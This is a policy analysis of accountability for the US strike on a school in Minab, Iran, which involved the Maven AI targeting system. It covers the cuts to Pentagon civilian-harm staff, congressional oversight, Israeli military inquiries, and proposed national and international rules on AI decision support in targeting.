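CNN's sources said that after a notable strike, the Defense Intelligence Agency almost always carries out a third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant images and intelligence. They said nobody had ordered one for Minab as of early July, and one source described the Pentagon as "in damage control". A year earlier, a review of this kind had contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job.

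A US official told CNN that the formal investigation replaced the third stage because a body with no part in the strike had to examine it. This is reasonable, since the agency that supplied the outdated label would have been reviewing its own mistake, but it doesn't explain why another agency could not have analysed the images. The official attributed the delay since April to failures that went back years and needed more study. That may be partly true, but it fits poorly with the report having been nearly finished for months.

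US officials have conceded little publicly. Cooper told Congress in May that the school was the only reported site that matched a US strike, and Trump accepted in July that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was a "possible" cause. The United States did not answer the UN mission's requests, so the mission had to infer what American staff knew from evidence outside the military.

According to Bloomberg, the unpublished report cites flawed intelligence, old imagery and an overreliance on AI as causes. The last cause seems at odds with what officials told The New York Times in March, that human error was more likely than a fault in new technology, but both could be right. Staff might have assumed that Maven had checked the record, trusted a summary without opening the images, or let the software fill the target list faster than anyone could review it. Different people would be responsible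 in each case. A phrase from anonymous officials can't show which of these happened, but the logs might.

### The US offices that investigate civilian harm

Minab is unusual because it drew worldwide attention. For most reports of civilian deaths, an investigation depends on whether the military has staff to carry it out.

In 2022, after press investigations into botched strikes, the Pentagon adopted a plan with 133 actions to prevent, record and respond to civilian harm. It set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, put specialists in the regional commands and began building a shared database of incidents. The plan also called for red teams to challenge the assumptions behind planned strikes and help prevent mistaken identifications. Most of this had ended by the end of 2025. The figures in the table come from DoD Inspector General (2026), from Turse and from Just Security's *Congress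 Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report*, which used research by the Center for Civilians in Conflict.

| | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist staff across the military | More than 160 | About a tenth of that |
| Center of Excellence | 40 | 9 |
| Central Command's civilian-harm team | 10 | 1 |
| Shared database | Due to start on 1 October 2025 | Funding stopped |
| Senior steering committee | Seven meetings in two years | None between December 2024 and September 2025 |
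| Yearly funding | $72.8 million estimated need | $11.6 million from Congress for 2026 |

Two federal laws still apply. One requires a policy on civilian casualties and a senior official to oversee compliance with it, and the other requires the Pentagon to run the centre. On 13 May 2026 the inspector general reported that the department "may not comply" with its own policy because it lacked many of the people and tools needed to carry it out. The centre also could not fully meet its legal duties, because the abandoned database was meant to serve three of the nine purposes the law sets for the centre.

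Just Security describes this as a finding that the Pentagon is violating the law. The inspector general worded it more cautiously, but wrote in one heading that the department lacks the personnel and tools for functions "required by law". Wes Bryant, who ran the centre's harm assessments until the Pentagon forced him out, told The Intercept (2026) that the report was "completely whitewashed" and that the centre was now "a shell on paper".

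Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, replied that the department complied with both laws because it had appointed the official and the centre still had full-time staff. He saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance. The inspector general answered that the laws also specify what the official and the centre must do. That is the better reading, because otherwise the Pentagon could satisfy the second law by keeping staff at the centre who did none of the work the law requires.

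Some of the weaknesses predated the cuts. The inspector general found that hiring had been slow from the start and that the steering committee didn't decide who was responsible for each action until December 2024. Even so, by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives. It then stopped or reversed much of the work, though Hegseth hadn't announced any decision to do so.

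In May a senator asked Cooper whether Central Command had looked into public reports of nearly 40 strikes on hospitals and schools in the war with Iran, and he said it had not. Five days later he told a House committee that he and his team had spent the weekend assessing the reports and that only the one from Minab matched a US strike. Reviewing 40 reports in two ten-hour days would allow half an hour for each, which is enough to compare a location with a strike log but hardly enough to investigate a disputed case. Cooper also testified that the campaign had used 13,629 munitions and that there was one active civilian-casualty investigation. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran, though some may have been Israeli strikes.

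Defence officials told The Intercept (2026) in August that the backlog would probably last several years. One asked how Central Command would handle hundreds of Iranian cases when its only specialist had not finished those from Yemen. Officials told Turse that the centre's remaining staff could not examine Minab at all.

Software may take over some of the work. In one Army exercise, an AI assistant that analyses data about the civilian surroundings of an operation cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97%. Such analysis could help planners a great deal, but the figure measures only speed, and someone still has to interview survivors and decide whether their accounts are credible.

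### Oversight by Congress

Congress can demand documents, question officials in public and withhold money. Its members have tried all three over Minab.

About two dozen Democratic senators asked for the complete, unredacted investigation in a letter of 13 July (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Later that month, Senator Tim Kaine asked more specific questions, including how analysts can report concerns about a target, what happens to the target after they do, who still had to sign the report, and why the school stayed on the list after an analyst raised concerns (Office of Senator Kaine, 2026). He set a deadline of 14 August.

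These letters had little force because Democrats were in the minority in both chambers and individual senators cannot issue subpoenas. The Senate's draft defence bill went further and would block three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget until he handed over the investigation. Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls' School Strike* (2026) described this as a sign of frustration in both parties. The limit would be an inconvenience to a defence secretary, but he could not ignore it once it became law.

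Congress has kept the civilian-harm laws but has been less successful at making them work. In May 2025 the Pentagon asked it to repeal the law requiring the centre, but the law is still in force. Congress also funded civilian-harm work in 2026 after the Pentagon tried to cut the funding, but Just Security could not establish whether the Pentagon had spent the money that way.

Congress held a hearing devoted to AI in targeting on 16 September. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). On 2 November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026, *Questions for Congress*) proposed questions for lawmakers to ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm.

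Officials can answer questions about policy just by describing the rules, as the Israeli military did when reporters asked about Lavender. Lawmakers would learn more from documents, such as the platform's log for the Minab file, the text of any warning on it, and records of how many minutes reviewers spent on each target that week. They could read these in a closed session if necessary, but the public would then have to rely on what lawmakers were free to say afterwards.

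### How Israel investigates its own strikes

Since 2014, a standing Israeli military fact-finding team, led by a general from outside the chain of command involved, has examined what the army calls "exceptional incidents". It sends its findings to the Military Advocate General, the army's chief lawyer, who decides whether to open a criminal investigation. Israel has a legal incentive to investigate because the International Criminal Court must leave a case to a state that is genuinely dealing with it.

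Militaries can investigate their own strikes quickly. On 1 April 2024 Israeli drones killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers in Gaza. Four days later the Israeli army published its main findings, which included mistaken identification and breaches of its own procedures. It dismissed two officers and reprimanded three commanders. It let a retired head of Australia's armed forces, acting for the Australian government, examine the inquiry. More than seven months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon had published nothing comparable.

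But six of the seven aid workers were foreigners from countries friendly to Israel, and few Palestinian families get such an answer. Action on Armed Violence, a British research charity, traced 52 cases from October 2023 to June 2025 in which the army said it had investigated or would investigate alleged abuses or unlawful killings. Seven had closed with no finding of fault, and 39 were still open or had no reported outcome. The charity relied on English-language news reports, so it may have missed some outcomes.

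The system is poorly suited to investigating AI-assisted targeting for two reasons. The Military Advocate General's office advises commanders on the law before attacks and decides on investigations after them, so it may have to judge a policy that its own lawyers approved. The team also examines incidents one at a time. If intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender are right, commanders had waived the duty to check the underlying intelligence. An inquiry into a single bombed house could then find that everyone had followed their orders, and never examine the decision to waive that check, which made the mistake likely.

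The American method has the same weakness, since a 15-6 investigation usually starts from one event. A general could widen it to cover the whole target list, and the reported findings suggest that the Minab investigation covered more than the officers on duty that morning.

### Secrecy and internal inquiries

Armed forces have good reasons to keep parts of an investigation secret. The United States and Iran were still fighting in November, and details of how American satellites or informants find targets could help Iran hide future ones. If an army published the features a targeting system uses to calculate a score, fighters would learn which habits to change. Witnesses may also be more candid when they don't expect their statements to be published. Internal investigators have the necessary clearances, understand the equipment and can order soldiers to cooperate.

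These reasons apply to only some of the facts. Iran would learn nothing useful from the date an American analyst last reviewed the school's record, or from whether a warning appeared on the screen. The U.S. military has separated sensitive information from what it can release before. Less than seven months after the 2015 attack on the hospital in Kunduz, while the war in Afghanistan was still going on, it released a redacted report of about 3,000 pages.

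Unpublished inquiries have a poor record. In 2021 the journalist Azmat Khan and The New York Times published an analysis of more than 1,300 confidential Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties, mostly from Iraq and Syria, obtained partly through lawsuits. Investigators visited the site of a strike in one case and interviewed survivors or witnesses in two. None of the records included a finding of wrongdoing. Investigators in the Barisha inquiry also did not interview the survivor, and that inquiry became public only through a lawsuit.

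Some of those assessments may have been right, but when the files are kept from the public, outsiders can't tell, and the people who wrote them have little reason to look harder. Publishing the reasons at least lets others find mistakes. When Israel's Military Advocate General closed the case of four boys killed on a Gaza beach in 2014, the published explanation described the place as a Hamas compound. Journalists who had watched the attack from a nearby hotel could then challenge that description.

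An internal inquiry is a sensible first step because nobody else can secure the logs and interview the crews as quickly. It should not be the final review if the command under investigation also controls the release of the report. An inspector or judge with a security clearance could read the full Minab file and say publicly whether the withheld passages protect intelligence sources or only the people who approved the strike.

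## Rules proposed or adopted for AI in targeting

Rules on how armed forces test and use targeting software could prevent some wrongful strikes and require armed forces to keep the evidence that investigators need. No treaty specifically regulates decision-support software, although some existing rules apply to it. Most diplomatic effort still goes into autonomous weapons.

### Rules in force

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires legal review of any "new weapon, means or method of warfare". A program that ranks buildings is hard to call a weapon because it injures nobody by itself. In April 2025 the ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* argued that such software can still be part of a "method" of warfare because it influences how armies use their weapons. On this view, states must review any decision-support system that forms part of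 the process of using a weapon, and update the review when they change the system or use it in a new way.

This reading gives the word "method" a meaning of its own, but it is broad enough to include weather forecasts and road maps, which also influence how armies use weapons. A workable definition might cover only software whose output can put a person or place on a target list.

The duty to update a weapons review could matter more than the first review. If the officers' accounts of Lavender are right, the Israeli army began to bomb people on Lavender's list without the checks it had previously required. That change would call for a new review even if nobody had altered the program. Neither Israel nor the United States has joined Additional Protocol I, though the United States reviews its weapons under its own policies.

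Even a thorough review has limits. An army can use almost any target-finding program lawfully if people check its output carefully enough, so a reviewer will usually approve it with conditions that someone then has to enforce. Outsiders can seldom tell whether anyone enforces them, because states rarely publish their reviews. A review of Maven would also probably not have revealed that one record in Iran was out of date.

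The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and updated it in 2023. The directive covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Maven does not fire weapons, so it does not clearly fall into either category. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, July 2026) argued that the definitions needed an update, which suggests that the Pentagon had not yet replaced them.

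The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many other governments and campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". West (2024) explains in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* that the United States avoids this phrase because an operator can have complete control of a weapon and still use it badly. This is a good point, especially for decision support. The commander in the cold store example had full control of the aircraft and still bombed four onion traders. But the American phrase sets no minimum, because what is "appropriate" varies with the weapon and the situation, so an army could claim that a one-minute review was appropriate.

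The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States developed in 2023, does cover decision support. It had 54 endorsing states by September 2024 but is not legally binding. Among other things, it asks states to ensure that:

- staff use "appropriate care" when they develop, deploy and use military AI
- the relevant defence personnel can audit the data and methods behind a system
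- users understand a system's limits well enough to judge its output and resist automation bias

"Appropriate care" is not a term from IHL or international criminal law. West, a Canadian law professor, takes it to mean a conscious decision for the particular situation, informed by how the system works, the user's training, knowledge of the target and its surroundings, and the requirements of IHL. By that standard, whoever gave the cold store analyst a few minutes and no linguist probably fell short. West adds that the standard mirrors commanders' existing duties under the law and military doctrine, so it adds little. The audit measure could be more useful to investigators, but under it states promise access only to their own defence staff, and no outside body checks whether they comply.

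### The international talks

Three sets of talks deal with military AI, and the one that has gone on longest does not cover decision support.

| Talks | Latest step | Result | Covers decision support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Review conference, November 2026 | Two more years of work on a text that may or may not be binding | No |
| UN General Assembly process on military AI | Informal exchanges in Geneva, June 2026 | An exchange of views, with no power to adopt rules | Yes |
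| Summits on responsible military AI | A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Non-binding principles, endorsed by 35 of the 85 countries present | Yes |

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 member states and restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. On 5 September 2026, after years of discussion, its members agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described this as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

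Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted the convention's review conference in November to open negotiations on binding rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes in detail how this failed. Løvold works for Lex International, which favours a treaty. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but the convention works by consensus and Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". By 3.30 a.m. on the last night, the draft used "elaborate" instead and no longer referred to "prohibitions and restrictions".

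The convention's expert group will draft an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. The United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia maintained that IHL already governs autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the outcome a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could see the glass as half empty.

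A binding treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not have applied to the Minab strike or to Lavender, because in both cases people reportedly approved the attacks. It could still affect decision-support software that is connected to autonomous weapons. The ICRC, for example, wants to stop such software from feeding targets directly into weapons that attack people without further human action.

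The General Assembly's process is broader. In December 2024 the Assembly asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views on military AI, and he summarised them in June 2025 in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025). A second resolution, in December 2025, led to the June 2026 exchanges. The Assembly deals with autonomous weapons in a separate resolution. The 163 votes for that resolution, reported in Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, therefore do not show how many states want rules on target recommendation.

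The summits on responsible military AI began in The Hague in 2023 and led to an expert commission, GC REAIM. Its report, *Responsible by Design* (2025), covers the risks and governance of military AI. The United States and China are leading developers of military AI, but neither endorsed the principles agreed at the A Coruña summit.

### Halting AI target recommendation

The most far-reaching proposal comes from Article 36, a British campaign group. Its paper *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (Guyot and Moyes, 2026) calls on states to stop using AI "as a basis for target recommendations" until rules exist. The proposed rules would prevent AI from being the primary basis for decisions about life and death, let people refuse to have their data used for targeting, and make states disclose which targeting functions they use and what harm results.

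Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), written for the June exchanges, supports a similar moratorium. It would last until states met several conditions, including that a system's speed and scale stay within what its users can mentally handle, and that armies not use unreliable data or data gathered in breach of human rights. The group also wants states to set out in their military doctrine how they will keep AI from lowering the standard of civilian protection. It argues that an army cannot excuse a missing check by citing time pressure it created itself.

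A halt would mainly address weak review, because it would remove the large number of suggestions that reviewers struggle to check. The condition on data would address some errors in lists of suspected fighters. A halt would do less to fix outdated records, since the Minab building's military label predated Maven, but a slower campaign might have given analysts more time to find the mistake.

Compliance would be hard to check. Inspectors can count missiles, but an army can copy a program or change its settings in minutes, and inspectors can't tell from a bombed building whether software suggested it as a target. Outsiders would depend on the disclosures that both groups demand. People would also argue over the word "basis". The Israeli military already says that Lavender is never the sole basis for identifying a target, so it could claim to comply with a ban on AI as the "primary basis" without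 changing anything.

Few civilians in a war zone could use the right to refuse, because most could not find out which army held their data, let alone send it an objection. Fighters would also have the strongest reason to refuse.

The most serious objection to a halt is that armies could lose tools that protect civilians. For example, software that compares images to find new bunkers can also find new playgrounds. Guyot and Moyes reply that imagined benefits should not outweigh the harm already seen in wars, where they find more attacks and very little human evaluation. Armed forces have not demonstrated the benefits, but the evidence that AI itself increased civilian harm is also weak. A narrower halt would meet much of the objection by stopping software from proposing targets while still letting armies use it to look for reasons not to attack.

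### Requirements for design and testing

The ICRC treats the two kinds of system differently. It wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, and ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to open negotiations on one. Three days after the review conference, Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*, told the Security Council that no technology should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control. For decision support, however, the organisation has so far offered states a list of preliminary recommendations:

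- Screens should show users how current the underlying data are and let them challenge the output.
- Developers should test systems with realistic civilian activity and an enemy who tries to deceive them, and should study how users are likely to behave.
- They should test a system again if damage assessments show that it performs worse than expected.
- Armies should first ask whether a task needs such a system at all, and then use it only for tasks on which they have tested it.

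The ICRC's proposal addresses stale data most directly. It would also help legal reviewers, who could check the screen design and the test results before an army used the system. But the ICRC does not propose an outside inspector, and the proposal's main weakness is that users can ignore what a good screen shows them. The databases reportedly marked the information on Iranian targets as needing an update, and commanders went ahead.

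In a stronger version, the platform would not forward a fixed target with an overdue record until an analyst had examined a recent image or a named officer had signed an override. If 300 of 1,000 planned targets had overdue records and each check took ten minutes, checking them all would take 50 hours. Seven analysts could do that in one shift. An investigator could later see whether anyone had made the check and who had signed any override. Staff could still click through the images without looking at them, so the army would also need to test staff with planted errors.

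### A pause after grave civilian harm

In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, Brian Hudson proposes a "civilian stop rule" under which credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a temporary suspension of the AI system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and the approval process, and a public explanation of the system's role. The ICRC has also recommended that armies retest or suspend systems when doubts arise about their reliability or lawful use.

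Hudson's proposal would help with missing evidence by forcing an inquiry before logs are lost and memories fade. It could also stop an error from recurring. Outsiders could check the trigger more easily than most, since journalists and families often know about a bombed school within hours, and they could see whether the promised explanation appeared. They would find it harder to tell whether the army had suspended the software, so the independent reviewer would need access to the platform.

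Hudson's comparison with software engineering supports only part of the proposal. Engineers set an "error budget", an agreed level of failure, and stop new releases when a service exceeds it, but the service normally keeps running. Applied to Maven, this would mean a freeze on new features or uses, which is much milder than a suspension. Grounding an aircraft type after a crash is a closer comparison to suspension.

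Suspending a system during a war could be dangerous. Hudson reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran, so a broad pause would have disrupted nearly the whole campaign. Staff might have gone back to slower methods that were no more accurate. An enemy could also try to trigger a pause by inventing civilian deaths or putting civilians near its weapons.

These problems are a reason to define "comparable missions" narrowly. After Minab, a pause could have covered strikes on fixed buildings whose records no one had recently checked, while strikes on missile launchers continued. The United States would have lost little, and analysts could have ended the pause by checking the records. Someone independent would also have to judge quickly whether the evidence was credible. If Central Command made that judgement, it would have a reason to keep finding the evidence inadequate.

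### Notifying legislatures

Malik and colleagues would require a government to notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon for an offensive operation that could affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would confirm that officials had assessed proportionality and describe the targets and foreseeable side effects. Committee members could then question the officials who carried out the internal review in a closed session. They argue that officials could easily write an empty notice but would find it much harder to keep up a false account under repeated questioning.

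Their proposal applies only to systems that can act without a person approving each engagement, so it does not cover decision support, but Congress could adapt it. US law already requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 48 hours of certain lethal or capture operations against specific people. A notice for each of 1,000 targets a day would be useless, but a government could report when it first uses a targeting program in a war, lowers the score needed to put people on a list, or shortens the required review. Such notices would address the lack of evidence and might discourage commanders from waiving checks informally.

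The main obstacle is that many oversight committees cannot lawfully receive this information. Malik and colleagues examined committees in the United States, Britain, India, Germany, France and Australia. They concluded that, at most, the two American intelligence committees could receive such a notice under existing law, and only for operations run under intelligence powers. British and Australian law gives committees access to secrets but generally does not let them examine particular operations still under way. Canada offers a model for reform, in which a minister can delay a review of a current operation but must give reasons and lift the delay when the operation ends.

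A government could also avoid the duty by never making the formal finding that triggers it. Malik and colleagues would therefore attach the duty to the authorisation. That helps, but a committee loyal to the government might still not ask difficult questions.

A more modest measure in the House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would, according to Hudson, direct the Pentagon to extend its AI policy to systems that materially influence target development, the choice of weapons or recommendations to attack. This would help close the gap that leaves platforms like Maven outside the rules for autonomous weapons, and so clarify the standard for using them. Congress could check whether the Pentagon had rewritten the policy, but would find it harder to check whether units followed it. The strongest objection is that the Pentagon would write the rules and judge its own compliance.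 It has already let most of its civilian-harm staff go, although the laws requiring that work remain in force.

### Whether existing law is enough

Opponents of new rules argue that the law already prohibits what critics fear. An attacker who doesn't make feasible checks breaks IHL whether the target came from a program or a paper file. West finds that armed forces can follow IHL with AI at least as well as with other modern technology, and that command responsibility and state responsibility are enough to maintain accountability. West thinks commanders still need predictable systems, proper training and disciplined troops.

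This argument is persuasive about the duties. The United States very probably broke its duty to verify the target at Minab, and a new treaty requiring it to verify targets would have added nothing. The argument is less persuasive about accountability. Command responsibility generally requires a crime by a subordinate, so it does not cover a chain of honest mistakes. Malik and colleagues also point to the Yugoslavia tribunal's 2004 appeal ruling in the case of the Croatian general Tihomir Blaškić, in which the judges rejected negligence as a basis for command responsibility and required information that put the commander on notice of crimes. The ICC's "should have known" test is broader only in what it requires of the commander's knowledge. State responsibility does cover Minab, but the families have no obvious court in which to bring a claim.

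A different objection is that new rules would restrain only careful states. An army that already tests its software would spend more time on paperwork, while one that ignores the existing law would ignore the new law too. If the careful army's software did reduce civilian harm, limits on it could lead to more deaths. The history of the mine convention partly supports this argument. The United States and Russia never joined it, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left because they fear a Russian attack.

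The objection that only careful states would follow the rules is strongest against a moratorium, which would ask some armies to give up a capability that their enemies keep. It is much weaker against rules that an army can follow without losing a battlefield advantage. Showing a reviewer how old a record is, or saving the version of a program that was used, does not help an enemy. Careful states also make mistakes, and their courts, legislatures and press can sometimes enforce the rules. A government can adopt such rules for its own forces without waiting for Russia to agree to negotiations.
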